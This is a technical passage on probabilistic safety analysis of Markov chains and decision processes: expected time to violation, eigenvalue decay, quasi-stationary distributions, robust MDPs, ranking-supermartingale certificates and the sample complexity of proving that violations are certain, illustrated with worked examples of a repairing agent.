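Suppose that a violation is almost sure from every state the chain can reach, and write h(s) for the expected number of steps until a violation from s. Then h is 0 for bad states, and for every other state

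h(s) = 1 + Σ P(s, t) × h(t), where the sum runs over all states t.

The chain takes one step, and the expected time from then on depends only on where that step leads. If the agent in variant A always works carefully, the equations are

- h(Idle) = 1 + h(Working)
- h(Working) = 1 + 0.9 h(Idle) + 0.1 h(Degraded)
- h(Degraded) = 1 + 0.99 h(Idle).

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives h(Idle) = 2.1 + 0.999 h(Idle), so the agent lasts 2,100 steps on average from Idle. It lasts 2,099 from Working and 2,080 from Degraded. If it always works fast, the equation for Idle becomes h(Idle) = 2 + 0.999 h(Idle), and the average from Idle is 2,000 steps. Both the careful and the fast agent start 1,000 jobs on average, but the careful one lasts 100 steps longer because one in ten of its jobs needs a repair.

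The expected time is finite only if a violation is certain. In the version of variant A in which one repair in a million ends in Parked, about one run in ten thousand never violates. These runs make the expected time infinite, although nearly all the others violate within some tens of thousands of steps. For an agent that chooses its actions, Forejt and colleagues define the smallest and largest expected times over all policies. The largest is 2,100 steps in variant A, but it is infinite in variants B and C because the agent can park.

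### A bound from distances and p_min

Someone who doesn't know the exact probabilities can still bound the expected time. Let D be the greatest distance to a bad state, meaning the largest number of transitions on a shortest path to one from any state the chain can reach. Let p_min be a known lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. Then the expected time to a violation is at most

D/(p_min)^D.

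Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove this with the block argument in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*. With blocks of D steps, the chain survives k blocks with probability at most (1 − (p_min)^D)^k. The expected time is the sum, over all n ≥ 0, of the probability of surviving n steps. Each block contributes D terms to this sum, so the total is at most D × Σ (1 − (p_min)^D)^k = D/(p_min)^D.

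The bound is exact for the two-state chain in which OK leads to Bad with probability one half. Here D is 1, p_min is 0.5, and the expected time is 2 steps. More generally, when D is 1 the bound is exact if every non-bad state leads to a bad state with probability exactly p_min. When D is larger, it is exact only if no transition is random, as in a chain that goes directly to a bad state in D steps.

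For the careful agent in variant A, D is 3 and p_min is 0.01, so the bound is three million steps, about 1,400 times the true value. It is so high because it covers the worst case, in which every step towards Bad has probability 0.01, but here only the failed repair is that unlikely.

Akshay and colleagues also find the bound loose in practice. Their test models have a goal state instead of a bad state, but the equations are the same. The longest expected time from any state was about 5 steps in a gridworld and 10,667 steps in a 100-state model where progress depended on a rare transition.

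### Ten faults in a row

Suppose a system has a fault at each step with probability p and violates its requirement after ten faults in a row. Any step without a fault resets the count to zero. The chain has a state for each count from 0 to 9 and a bad state for 10. For every p strictly between 0 and 1, the chain has the same graph and a violation is certain.

Write E(k) for the expected time until the first run of k faults. The system first needs k − 1 faults in a row, which takes E(k − 1) steps on average. At the next step it either has another fault or has to start again, so

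E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(k).

Solving for E(k) gives (E(k − 1) + 1)/p, and therefore

E(10) = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^10.

For p = 0.9 this is about 19 steps, and for p = 0.1 it is 11,111,111,110 steps. At one step per second, the first system lasts about 19 seconds on average and the second about 350 years.

The two chains have the same graph, the same D of 10, and the same smallest transition probability of 0.1, which is the probability of a fault in one chain and of a reset in the other. The bound is therefore 100 billion steps for both. It is nine times too high for one chain and about five billion times too high for the other.

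No chain with D = 10 and p_min = 0.1 takes longer on average than the second system. To see this, let M be the longest expected time from any state of such a chain. From each non-bad state, the chain moves one step closer to a bad state with probability at least 0.1, and wherever else it goes, the expected time left is at most M. The worst case is a chain that moves closer with probability exactly 0.1 and otherwise returns to a state from which the expected time is M, as the counter does. So a bound that uses only D and p_min must grow exponentially with D. The formula D/(p_min)^D overstates the worst case by a factor of at most D.

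### The long-run decay rate

The survival curve has a simple shape in the long run. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities between the reachable non-bad states. The sum of a row of T^n is the probability of surviving n steps from that row's state.

An eigenvalue of T is a number λ such that Tv = λv for some non-zero vector v. Let r be the largest eigenvalue. If the non-bad states can all reach one another without passing through a bad state, the probability of surviving n steps falls roughly like r^n. For the careful agent in variant A, the equations Tv = rv are

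- r v(Idle) = v(Working)
- r v(Working) = 0.9 v(Idle) + 0.1 v(Degraded)
- r v(Degraded) = 0.99 v(Idle).

Together they give r³ = 0.9r + 0.099, whose largest solution is about 0.99952. The agent survives 1,000 steps with probability 62% and 10,000 steps with probability 0.85%. Half of all runs have violated by about step 1,456, and about 63% have violated before the average of 2,100 steps, because a minority of long runs raises the average.

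Colonius and Rasmussen (2020), in *Quasi-ergodic limits for finite absorbing Markov chains*, note that absorption is certain from every state exactly when all the eigenvalues of T lie strictly inside the unit circle, that is, when r is less than 1. This is equivalent to the criterion for bottom components. If T contains a closed class, a set of non-bad states that no transition leaves, then a chain in that set survives forever, so the entries of T^n do not all go to zero and r is 1. If there is no such set, the entries all go to zero by the block argument, so r is less than 1. The graph therefore determines whether r equals 1, but when r is less than 1 its value depends on the transition probabilities.

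A numerical calculation of r may round a value slightly below 1 to exactly 1. In the system that violates after ten faults in a row, with p = 0.01, r is smaller than 1 by about 10^−20. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so r becomes 1 and the system looks perfectly safe. A graph search avoids this error.

The survival curve can also fall more slowly than r^n when some non-bad states cannot return to others. Suppose that a part wears out with probability 0.001 per step, and that a worn part breaks with probability 0.001 per step. The only eigenvalue is 0.999, but the probability of surviving n steps is

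0.999^n + n × 0.001 × 0.999^(n−1).

After 10,000 steps this is about 0.05%, eleven times 0.999^n alone. Colonius and Rasmussen analyse such chains in general, including the powers of n that multiply the exponential decay.

### How a system looks while it survives

Darroch and Seneta (1965), in *On Quasi-Stationary Distributions in Absorbing Discrete-Time Finite Markov Chains*, observed that a chain may take so long to be absorbed that its distribution over the other states settles first. They called this a quasi-stationary distribution, and it describes how likely the system is to be in each state, given that it has not yet violated. A system that starts with this distribution still has it after any number of steps, as long as it has not violated by then.

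For the careful agent in variant A, the quasi-stationary distribution is about 47.6% Idle, 47.6% Working and 4.8% Degraded. The risk at the next step is 0.048 × 0.01, or about 0.00048, which equals 1 − r. If the system starts in this distribution, its probability of surviving n steps is exactly r^n, so the constant-risk model holds even though its states carry very different risks.

Méléard and Villemonais (2011) report in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* that demographers have seen a similar pattern in mortality, which rises with age but can level off in the very old. They prove that the risk approaches a constant whenever the distribution of the surviving systems settles. In a finite chain, it always settles if the non-bad states can all reach one another and the chain is aperiodic. The fast agent in variant A is periodic. If it starts in Idle, it can violate only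 on even-numbered steps, so its risk alternates between 0 and 0.001 forever.

The quasi-stationary distribution is of little use if most systems violate before they settle. Méléard and Villemonais illustrate this with a population of between 1 and 100 animals that changes by one at random and can be wiped out by a catastrophe. Its distribution settles at a rate of 0.098, whatever the rate of catastrophes. With a catastrophe rate of 0.001, nearly every population is still alive when the distribution gets close to its limit, but with a rate of 0.5, fewer than one in a million is.

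The careful agent settles within about 50 steps and lasts 2,100 on average, so there is plenty of time to observe its settled behavior, but those observations give little information about its future. In variant C, where an agent that works carefully and never parks cannot commit a violation, the long-run shares of time in the three states differ from the figures above by less than 0.02 percentage points.

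Records of past behaviour can also make a surviving system look safer than it is. Suppose that repairs in variant A went wrong half the time. At any given moment, 4.9% of surviving agents would be in Degraded, but survivors would on average have spent only 2.6% of their past there, because most agents that had been there more often would not have survived. Colonius and Rasmussen explain that these long-run averages over the past, given survival, follow their own distribution, which they call quasi-ergodic.

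### Walking machines that are certain to fall

These quantities are useful in robotics. A simple walking robot is certain to fall eventually on uneven ground whose slope varies according to a normal distribution. It is not stable by the usual standard, yet some such robots walk for a very long time. In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) call these robots metastable, a term from physics for states that last a long time but are certain to end. The paper measures their stability by the mean first-passage time, the expected number of steps before a fall.

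Byl and Tedrake's simplest model is a wheel without a rim, which rolls downhill on eight spokes. The slope changes at random at each step, with a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. To get a finite chain, they reduce the possible speeds to 250 values and add a state for failure. The largest eigenvalue for the states other than failure is 0.999998446, which gives an expected time to failure of about 640,000 steps. The next eigenvalue is about 0.5, so the effect of the starting speed roughly halves with every step. The expected time to failure is therefore almost the same for every starting speed.

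This number is close to 1/(1 − r) only because the wheel settles long before it fails. With ten faults in a row and p = 0.9, r is about 0.918 and 1/(1 − r) is about 12 steps, but the true average is 19.

Byl and Tedrake also compare two walkers with different weight distributions. On a constant slope of 4 degrees, each can walk forever from a suitable start. When the slope varies with a standard deviation of half a degree, both are certain to fall, but one takes about 180,000 steps on average before falling and the other about 20. Neither the noiseless model nor the fact that both eventually fall shows this difference.

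For very smooth ground, the expected time to failure exceeds about 10^14 steps, and the software can no longer calculate it. Dividing the state space into a finite set of states also adds a little noise, which could create a path to failure that the real machine doesn't have. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) applies the same measure to walking policies learned by a neural network.

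### Risk over a limited time

Many systems have a planned lifetime, and then the natural measure is the finite-horizon risk, the probability of a violation within n steps. Write x(n, s) for this probability from state s. It is 1 for bad states and x(0, s) = 0 for all others, and for n of at least 1

x(n, s) = Σ P(s, t) × x(n − 1, t).

A computer can calculate the values in order, starting from n = 0. When an agent chooses its actions, the computer takes the smallest value over the available actions at each step, and the best action may depend on how many steps remain.

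Discounted risk, which counts a violation at step n as γ^n for a discount factor γ, needs no fixed horizon. It equals the probability of a violation if, before every step, the system retires safely with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.999, it retires after about 1,000 steps on average. In the earlier three-state example, discounting in effect adds an edge from every non-bad state to the safe state Off. With these edges in the graph, no violation is certain, so a violation that is certain without discounting always has a discounted value below 1.

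The following table compares four systems in which a violation is certain, with γ = 0.999 in the last column.

| System | Expected steps | Risk within 1,000 steps | Risk within 10,000 steps | Discounted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A, careful | 2,100 | 37.9% | 99.1% | 32.2% |
| Variant A, fast | 2,000 | 39.4% | 99.3% | 33.3% |
| Ten faults, p = 0.9 | 19 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 98.2% |
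| Ten faults, p = 0.1 | 11 billion | 0.000009% | 0.00009% | 0.000009% |

Both measures reward an agent for delaying a violation, even if it gets no more work done. A finite horizon can also reward it for leaving a fault that may cause a violation after the deadline. Suppose repairs in variant A went wrong with probability 0.02, so that the agent should normally work fast. With one step left, it should instead work carefully, because a fault it leaves behind cannot cause a violation before the deadline. A designer who expects the machine to stay in use can avoid this by also penalizing the agent for ending in Degraded.

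Over a limited time, a system that is certain to violate eventually may be much safer than one that is not. In variant B, an agent that works carefully, repairs the first fault and parks at the second has a 1% chance of ever violating, and nearly all of that risk falls within its first hundred steps or so. The system with ten faults in a row and p = 0.1 is certain to violate, but its risk reaches 1% only after more than 100 million steps.

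## Zero probability, small probability and what samples can show

Even a transition that happens once in a trillion steps can make a violation certain. Suppose variant C lacks the action "park", so the agent cannot reach Parked and has to keep working. If repairs never fail, an agent that works carefully never violates. If each repair goes wrong with some probability f above zero, the agent can reach Bad from Idle, Working and Degraded, so a violation is certain under every policy.

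### A jump at zero

The table below is for an agent that always works carefully. On average, such an agent needs a repair every 21 steps and therefore lasts 21/f steps.

| Probability f that a repair fails | Expected steps to a violation | Risk within 10,000 steps | Probability of eventual violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,100 | 99.1% | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 210,000 | 4.6% | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 21 million | 0.048% | 1 |
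| 0 | never | 0 | 0 |

For any fixed number of steps, the risk of violation is a sum of finitely many products of transition probabilities, so it shrinks smoothly to zero as f does. As the number of steps grows, this risk converges to the probability of eventual violation, which is 1 for every positive f but 0 for f = 0. If repairs become ten thousand times more reliable, the violation takes about ten thousand times as long to occur on average, but its probability is still 1.

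Most new transitions have a milder effect. A rare transition can raise the probability of a violation from 0 to 1 only if it leads out of a safe bottom component, because the chain can then no longer stay there for ever. In variant A, for instance, a one-in-a-million chance of parking after a repair barely lowered the probability of a violation.

If a repair can lead either to Bad or to an automatic shutdown, the probability of a violation depends on the ratio of the two risks, as in the earlier example with Off. A designer who knows only that both risks are positive and below one in a billion knows almost nothing about this ratio.

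The discontinuity at zero also affects which policy is best. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call a requirement robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model is also nearly the best for the real process. They show that staying safe for ever is not robust, because an error of one in a billion in the model can turn the best policy into the worst. Suppose that at each step an agent can wait, which leads to a bad state with probability d, or jump, which leads to permanent safety with probability d and to a bad state otherwise. If d is one in a billion, waiting for ever is certain to end in a violation, so the best policy is to jump at once, even though it will almost certainly fail. If d is zero, waiting is always safe and jumping is certain to cause a violation.

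Discounted rewards are robust, which is one reason learning algorithms use them. But Alur and colleagues prove that when a safety requirement is translated into a robust objective, such as a discounted reward, a nearly optimal policy for that objective is not guaranteed to be nearly optimal for the original requirement. Their result covers translations that are made without knowing the transition probabilities and that use at most one step of the real process for each step of the translated one.

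### Models with sets of possible probabilities

One response is to replace each estimated distribution with a set of possible ones, which gives a robust decision process. Each time the agent takes an action, an opponent sees it and picks the next state's distribution from that action's set. The opponent may pick differently each time.

*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that determines when the agent can reach a target with probability one against every opponent. The algorithm accesses the sets of distributions only through two subroutines, called oracles, which answer yes-or-no questions about a state s and a set of states B.

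- Does the agent have an action in s that has a non-zero chance of leading into B, whichever distribution the opponent picks?
- Whatever action the agent takes in s, can the opponent pick a distribution with a non-zero chance of leading into B?

The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Start with the target and use the first oracle to add states, one layer at a time, from which the agent can force a non-zero chance of entering the set collected so far.
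2. If no states are left over, stop. From every remaining state, the agent can reach the target almost surely.
3. Otherwise, the opponent can keep the agent away from the target for ever from each of the states left over. Start with these states and use the second oracle to add those from which the opponent can force a non-zero chance of entering the set.
4. Delete all the states collected in step 3, along with every action that might lead to them, and return to step 1.

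For an ordinary decision process, in which each set contains a single distribution, this computes the same states as the two-loop algorithm. With n states, it makes O(n³) oracle calls. Each call takes polynomial time if the sets are defined by linear inequalities, as interval sets are.

The proof uses the block argument again. When step 1 leaves nothing over, the agent can reach the target within n steps with at least some fixed positive probability, whatever the opponent does. This probability has a positive minimum because Asadi and colleagues assume that every set of distributions is compact, which means that it contains its limits. Without this assumption, the result can fail. Suppose a repair may go wrong with any positive probability up to 0.001. The opponent could choose 0.001 for the first repair and halve it for each later one. A violation would then be possible at every repair,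 but the total probability of one ever happening would not exceed 0.002.

Asadi and colleagues also prove that if the agent can reach the target with probability arbitrarily close to one, then some policy reaches it with probability one. This was false in the snowball game because both players chose at the same time. Here the opponent moves after the agent, and a single deterministic memoryless policy works from every state where the agent can succeed.

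The experiments compare the algorithm with an earlier method that computes long-run average rewards. They use grids of up to 80 by 80 cells on which the agent may slip, and 24 standard models with up to 10,000 states. With a 60-second limit, the new algorithm solved 426 of 432 instances and the older method solved 81. The older method cannot handle one of the three kinds of set. Without those instances, the new algorithm solved 283 of 288 and the older method 81. On the 81 instances that both solved, the new algorithm took about 0.1 seconds on average and the older method took more than six seconds.

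The older method is slower partly because it calculates a number, while the new one gives only a yes or no. Some of the sets are much larger than ordinary estimation error would produce. The experiments allow distances of up to 1.5, but the largest difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so in the instances that measure distance by that difference, the opponent can sometimes choose any distribution. The results are good evidence that the new method is fast, but they don't show how often it would give a useful answer for a model estimated from data.

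### What an interval that includes zero does to the graph

In the support graph of an ordinary chain, each transition is either present or absent. When transition probabilities are given as intervals, a transition can also be optional. It is certainly present if the interval's lower end is above zero, certainly absent if the upper end is zero, and optional if the interval runs from zero to a positive number.

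For the careful agent in variant C without parking, suppose a repair fails with a probability between 0.000001 and 0.001. With Bad as the target, step 1 of the algorithm collects Degraded, then Working, then Idle. No states are left over, so a violation is certain for every probability in the interval. If the lower bound is zero instead, a violation is possible but not certain. The first oracle returns no for Degraded because the opponent can choose zero, so step 1 collects no states beyond Bad. By the second oracle, the opponent can force a non-zero chance of moving from Degraded to Bad, and therefore of reaching Bad from Working and Idle.

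An optional transition can also block a proof in the other direction. Suppose repairs again fail with probability at least 0.000001, but may also lead to Parked with a probability between 0 and 0.001. The first pass leaves only Parked. The second oracle then adds Degraded, because the opponent can make parking possible, followed by Working and Idle. So a violation is no longer certain. A proof that violation is certain, or that it is impossible, has to work both with and without each optional transition.

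If the unknown failure probability is a constant, the careful agent's true probability of eventual violation is either 0 or 1. A designer who is 70% sure that repairs can never fail should therefore put the probability of an eventual violation at 30%. This number doesn't depend on how large the failure probability might be.

The shape of the sets also matters. A common choice is to include every distribution within some distance of the estimate. Asadi and colleagues point out that the opponent can then give any next state a non-zero probability after any action. In such a model even Parked is unsafe, because "stay" might lead to Bad, and no policy can guarantee safety from any state.

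Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only transitions that the estimate already contains. This assumes that the estimated graph has no missing transitions, which is in doubt when a rare failure has never been observed. The sets may still allow transitions to disappear. If the estimated chance of a failed repair is 0.01, and distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the opponent can remove the failure with a distance of 0.02, using 0.01 to lower its probability to zero and 0.01 to raise the probability of success. The graph is fixed only if the allowed distance is smaller than that.

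### What a clean record can rule out

The second response is to collect more data. Suppose that an engineer has watched a repair N times and never seen it fail. If its true failure probability were f, the chance of this record would be (1 − f)^N. For f equal to one in a million, it drops to 5% only when

N = ln 0.05/ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3.0 million.

So it takes about three million clean repairs to rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure probability of one in a million or more. The careful agent needs a repair only once every 21 steps, so three million repairs would take about 63 million steps, or 120 years at one step a minute.

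N clean trials give an upper limit of roughly 3/N on the failure probability, and no finite number of trials brings that limit to zero. Clean trials therefore cannot distinguish a repair that never fails from one that fails extremely rarely, even though the probability of eventual violation is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Evidence that a transition exists is different, because a single observation settles it. If the full list of states is known, and samples have revealed a path to a bad state from every one of them, then a violation is certain and no confidence level is needed. Any unseen transitions can also lead only to states on the list, all of which can reach a bad state. But nobody can say in advance how many samples it will take to find these paths.

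### Ranking supermartingales

Akshay and colleagues study this difficulty for a fixed policy and a target that it should reach almost surely. The target can be a goal or a set of bad states, since the mathematics is the same. They look for a certificate called a ranking supermartingale, which is a function V that gives every state a non-negative rank. From every state outside the target, the expected rank after one step must be lower than the current rank by at least some fixed amount c > 0:

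V(s) ≥ Σ P(s, t) × V(t) + c, where the sum runs over all states t.

If such a function exists, the chain reaches the target almost surely. To see why, add c to the rank for every step taken before the target is reached. The sum is non-negative and never rises in expectation, so by a classical theorem the probability that it ever reaches a level L is at most V(s)/L. On a run that never reaches the target, the sum eventually passes every L. The probability of such a run is therefore at most V(s)/L for every L, so it is zero.

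In a finite chain, the expected number of steps to the target is a certificate whenever one exists. For the careful agent in variant A, with Bad as the target, the ranks are the expected times calculated earlier: 2,100 for Idle, 2,099 for Working, 2,080 for Degraded and 0 for Bad. From Working, the expected rank after one step is 0.9 × 2,100 + 0.1 × 2,080 = 2,098, which is one lower than Working's rank, as required. Parked has to be left out of this model because it cannot reach Bad, and a certificate exists only if every state reaches the target almost surely.

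Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can check the inequality one state at a time. Akshay and colleagues ask whether someone who can only sample transitions can find a certificate or check a proposed one.

### A three-state example

They prove that neither can be done with a guarantee if the number of samples may depend only on the size of the model and the confidence required. The proof uses a chain with three states. From q0 the chain moves to the target q2 with probability p and otherwise to q1. From q1 it moves to q2 with probability e and otherwise stays where it is. If e is positive, the chain reaches q2 almost surely. If e is zero, a chain that enters q1 stays there forever.

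The two cases look identical until someone observes the transition from q1 to q2. For p = 0 and an allowed error of 5%, Akshay and colleagues derive a lower bound of ln 0.05/ln(1 − e) samples. When e is one in a million, this is the three million above. Since e can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for all three-state chains.

This argument is sound for checking a certificate, because the same ranks are valid when e is positive and invalid when it is zero. It has a gap when applied to finding a certificate, because a learner could output the ranks 2, 1 and 0 for q0, q1 and q2 without taking any samples. Those ranks satisfy the inequality for every positive e.

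A different example closes the gap. Suppose two states, a and b, lead to each other, and one of them also leads to the target with a tiny probability e. If that state is a, then b leads only to a, so b must have the higher rank. If it is b, then a must have the higher rank, so no ranks are valid in both cases. The samples look the same until the rare transition occurs, so a learner who has not seen it can do no better than guess. The conclusion therefore holds, with a slightly smaller bound of ln 0.1/ln(1 − e), or about 2.3 million samples when e is one in a million.

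### Learning a policy from samples

Earlier work had reached similar limits for learning a policy. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The number of samples may depend on the requirement, but it must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the process and the accuracy and confidence wanted. They prove that this is possible for a requirement in linear temporal logic if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run meets it. "No violation in the first 1,000 steps" meets this condition, but "no violation ever" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

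Their basic example has a start, a good state and a trap. One action leads to the good state with probability p, and the other leads to the trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays at the start. The agent doesn't know which action is which and can't find out until one of them moves it from the start. If that never happens during training, it has to guess.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every other requirement by showing that each has a pattern of events that can repeat any number of times before a further event changes the outcome. For "no violation ever", the pattern is a safe step and the further event is a violation. Requiring a transition of probability p before that further event reproduces the basic example. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety requirements.

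Yang and colleagues also ran several published learning algorithms on this example with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, using up to 100,000 samples. As p fell, the algorithms needed many more samples to find a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time. Since p is unknown in practice, a user cannot tell whether a given number of samples is enough.

### What a known p_min changes

All these examples rely on a transition whose probability may be arbitrarily small. The usual remedy is to assume a known lower bound, p_min, on non-zero transition probabilities. A transition is then either absent or common enough to show up eventually.

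With this assumption, a clean record can be evidence that a transition doesn't exist. Suppose p_min is 0.001. If a repair could fail, it would do so with at least this probability, and the chance of 2,995 clean repairs in a row would be below 5%. An observer can detect a bottom component this way by watching a run until it seems to have settled in a set of states, then waiting until it has visited each of them often enough. To keep the total error to 5% across the careful agent's three working states, she can allow a third of it for each state, which requires 4,093 visits to each. The run visits Degraded least often, so she needs about 86,000 steps. If she tests several candidate sets, she also has to divide the error among those tests.

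Akshay and colleagues use p_min to find a certificate. Their method estimates the transition probabilities, computes the expected time to the target in the estimated model, and uses these times as ranks in the real one. Let B be the largest rank and η the total error, meaning the sum of the absolute errors over all transition probabilities. The expected rank after a step can differ between the two models by at most B × η. In the estimated model it falls by exactly one at every step, so in the real model it falls by at least

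1 − B × η.

The certificate is therefore valid if η is less than 1/B. For the careful agent B is 2,100, so the total error has to be below about 0.0005.

Guaranteeing this in advance requires a limit on B before there is a model. The bound on expected times, calculated from p_min and the greatest distance D to the target, provides one. It uses p_min/2 in place of p_min because an estimate may be lower than the true probability. The condition becomes η < (p_min/2)^D/D. For the careful agent, with D = 3 and p_min = 0.01, the full method is set to achieve a total error of half this value, about two in a hundred million. Estimating the 10% chance of a fault this precisely would take hundreds of trillions of samples. The learner doesn't know D either, and can only assume that it is at most one less than the number of states.

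Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the number of samples must grow exponentially with D. It need not if the learner can sample any state on request, because certainty depends only on the graph, which is much easier to learn than the probabilities. For the careful agent, 408 samples each of Idle, Working and Degraded are enough to reveal a path to Bad from all three with 95% confidence. The learner can then write down a certificate without estimating any probabilities, by giving Bad rank 0, Degraded 40,000, Working 40,200 and Idle 40,201. Each increase is smaller than the one before by a factor of 2/p_min, which is 200 here. Each state has at least a 1% chance of moving one step closer to Bad, and that is enough to lower the expected rank even if the other outcomes raise it. The ranks are valid for any transition probabilities of at least 0.01 on these four states, as long as the observed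 transitions exist.

The same construction works in general, and the number of samples per state grows only like the logarithm of the number of states, divided by p_min. However, the expected rank may fall by only a very small amount at each step, so these ranks give much less information about timing than the expected times do. A learner who cannot choose which state to sample must also wait to reach each state. In the system that violates after ten faults in a row, with p = 0.1, reaching a count of nine even once takes about a billion steps.

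### Seven test models

Akshay and colleagues test how strict the condition η < 1/B is in practice. For each of seven small models, they compute the certificate, change the transition probabilities slightly, and treat the changed model as the real one. They then calculate the smallest expected fall in rank from any state. The certificate is valid if this number is positive.

| Model | Total error η | Largest rank B | Guaranteed fall, 1 − B × η | Actual smallest fall |
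|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward moves rare | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| Cycle, one rare forward move | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
| Cycle, forward moves of 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Five states without cycles | 0.010 | 3.1 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Six-state chain | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| 100 states | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

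The condition holds for four of the models and fails for three, but all seven certificates remain valid. The condition is stricter than necessary because it multiplies the error in the whole model by the largest rank in the model. Whether a certificate holds at a given state depends on the error in that state's own transitions and on how much the ranks of its possible next states differ. In the 100-state model, one rare transition makes B very large but has little effect elsewhere.

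This is encouraging but limited evidence. The tests used selected models with a single change to each, and every number was calculated exactly, so none of the errors came from sampling. A small total error also doesn't protect a certificate in general. An error of 0.01 is enough to delete a transition of probability 0.005, and if that transition was the only way to the target, the certificate is worthless. The tests show that the condition can fail without harm, but not how often a certificate learned from real samples would be valid.

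### Who could know p_min

Akshay and colleagues describe the assumption of a known p_min as standard and mild, because it applies only to transitions that exist. How mild it is depends on where the value of p_min comes from.

The bound on p_min is easiest to find when somebody designed the system's randomness, because anyone who can read the program can calculate it. A program that tosses a fair coin has a p_min of one half, and a device that picks one of 65,024 addresses uniformly makes each choice with probability 1/65,024. The bound for a simulator can be calculated the same way, but the result carries over to the real system only if the two have the same transitions.

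Justifying a value of p_min is much harder for physical failures. A manufacturer may be able to show that a part fails at most once in a million uses. But p_min is a lower bound, so it requires a claim that the part either never fails in a certain way or does so at least once in a million uses. Reliability tests don't support such a claim, and better engineering makes it less plausible, since each improvement lowers the probability of failures without making them impossible.

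Past data cannot supply the bound either. Even if the rarest transition in a log occurred once in a thousand steps, transitions that have yet to occur could be much rarer. A modeller can instead impose a bound by ignoring every transition rarer than, say, one in a billion, but a proof that the model has no violations no longer shows that the system has none.

Even a well-founded bound can become too small to be useful when parts are combined. If ten independent parts move at the same time, and each has a transition of probability 0.01, the combined system has one of probability 0.01^10, or 10^−20. Ruling out a transition this rare by sampling the whole system would take about 3 × 10^20 samples. Sampling each part separately takes far fewer samples, but it requires knowing that the parts are independent.

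Yang and colleagues list other ways to obtain a guarantee. One is to know how long the process takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, which is no easier to establish than p_min. Another is to accept whatever accuracy the samples support, though the resulting bound may be too wide to be informative. A third is to change the requirement, most simply by limiting it to a fixed number of steps.

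A clean record can bound the risk over a fixed number of steps without any p_min. Three million clean repairs show, at 95% confidence, that a repair fails with a probability of at most about one in a million. If conditions stay the same, the next 10,000 repairs then carry a total risk of at most about 1%. Supporting a 1% limit this way takes about 300 clean repairs for every future repair, so an agent meant to run forever would need an infinite record.

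## Infinite state spaces, changing risks and hidden states

The results so far assume finitely many states, transition probabilities that stay fixed or at least never shrink towards zero, and an agent that knows which state it is in. If any of these assumptions fails, the support graph may no longer determine whether a violation is certain.

### A counter with no upper limit

Suppose a workshop keeps a stock of spare parts. At each step the stock rises by one with probability p and otherwise falls by one, and running out is the violation. The stock can grow without limit, so the chain has infinitely many states. Its graph is the same for every p strictly between 0 and 1, and every state has a path to 0. In a finite chain, having such a path from every state would make a violation certain. Esparza, Gaiser and Kiefer use this random walk in *Proving Termination of Probabilistic Programs Using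 Patterns* to show that the graph of an infinite chain may not determine whether a violation is certain, because the walk is certain to reach 0 only if p is at most 1/2.

To see why, let x be the probability that a stock of one part ever runs out. Either the stock falls to 0 at once, or it rises to 2 and then has to come down by one part twice, each time with probability x. So

x = (1 − p) + p x².

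The solutions are 1 and (1 − p)/p. As with the reachability equations for decision processes, the true value is the smaller solution, which is 1 if p is at most 1/2 and (1 − p)/p if p is larger. A stock of k parts runs out with probability x^k. For p = 0.51, a single part runs out with probability 96%, but a stock of 100 runs out with probability less than 2%.

The timing also differs from that of a finite chain. Novozhilov, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Counter Programs*, distinguish three cases. If p is below 1/2, the walk reaches 0 almost surely and in finite expected time. From a stock of one, that time is 1/(1 − 2p) steps, or 50 steps for p = 0.49. If p is above 1/2, the walk may never reach 0. If p is exactly 1/2, it reaches 0 almost surely, but the expected time is infinite, which cannot happen in a finite chain.

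### Where the finite proof breaks down

The block argument for finite chains requires a smallest non-zero transition probability and a greatest distance to a bad state. The walk has a smallest non-zero probability, the smaller of p and 1 − p, but it has no greatest distance, because a stock of k parts is k steps from 0. The chance of going straight from k to 0 is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows, so it has no positive lower bound that holds for every state.

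McIver and Morgan (2016), in *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs*, use a general zero-one law. If the probability of eventually reaching the target is at least some fixed ε > 0 from every state, then it is one. In a finite chain, a path to the target from every state guarantees such an ε. In the walk with p = 0.6, the probability of ever running out from a stock of k is (2/3)^k. This is less than 2% for a stock of 10 and about 2.5 × 10^−18 for a stock of 100, so no fixed ε works for every stock.

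For p = 1/2 the law applies, but establishing ε is hard without already knowing the answer. A ranking supermartingale cannot help, because one exists only if the expected time to reach the target is finite. McIver and Morgan's rule instead uses a non-negative function V that is zero exactly at the target and meets two weaker conditions.

- V never rises in expectation, though it need not fall.
- From any state where V has the value v, it falls by at least d(v) with probability at least r(v). Both d and r must be positive for every v > 0, but they may shrink as v grows.

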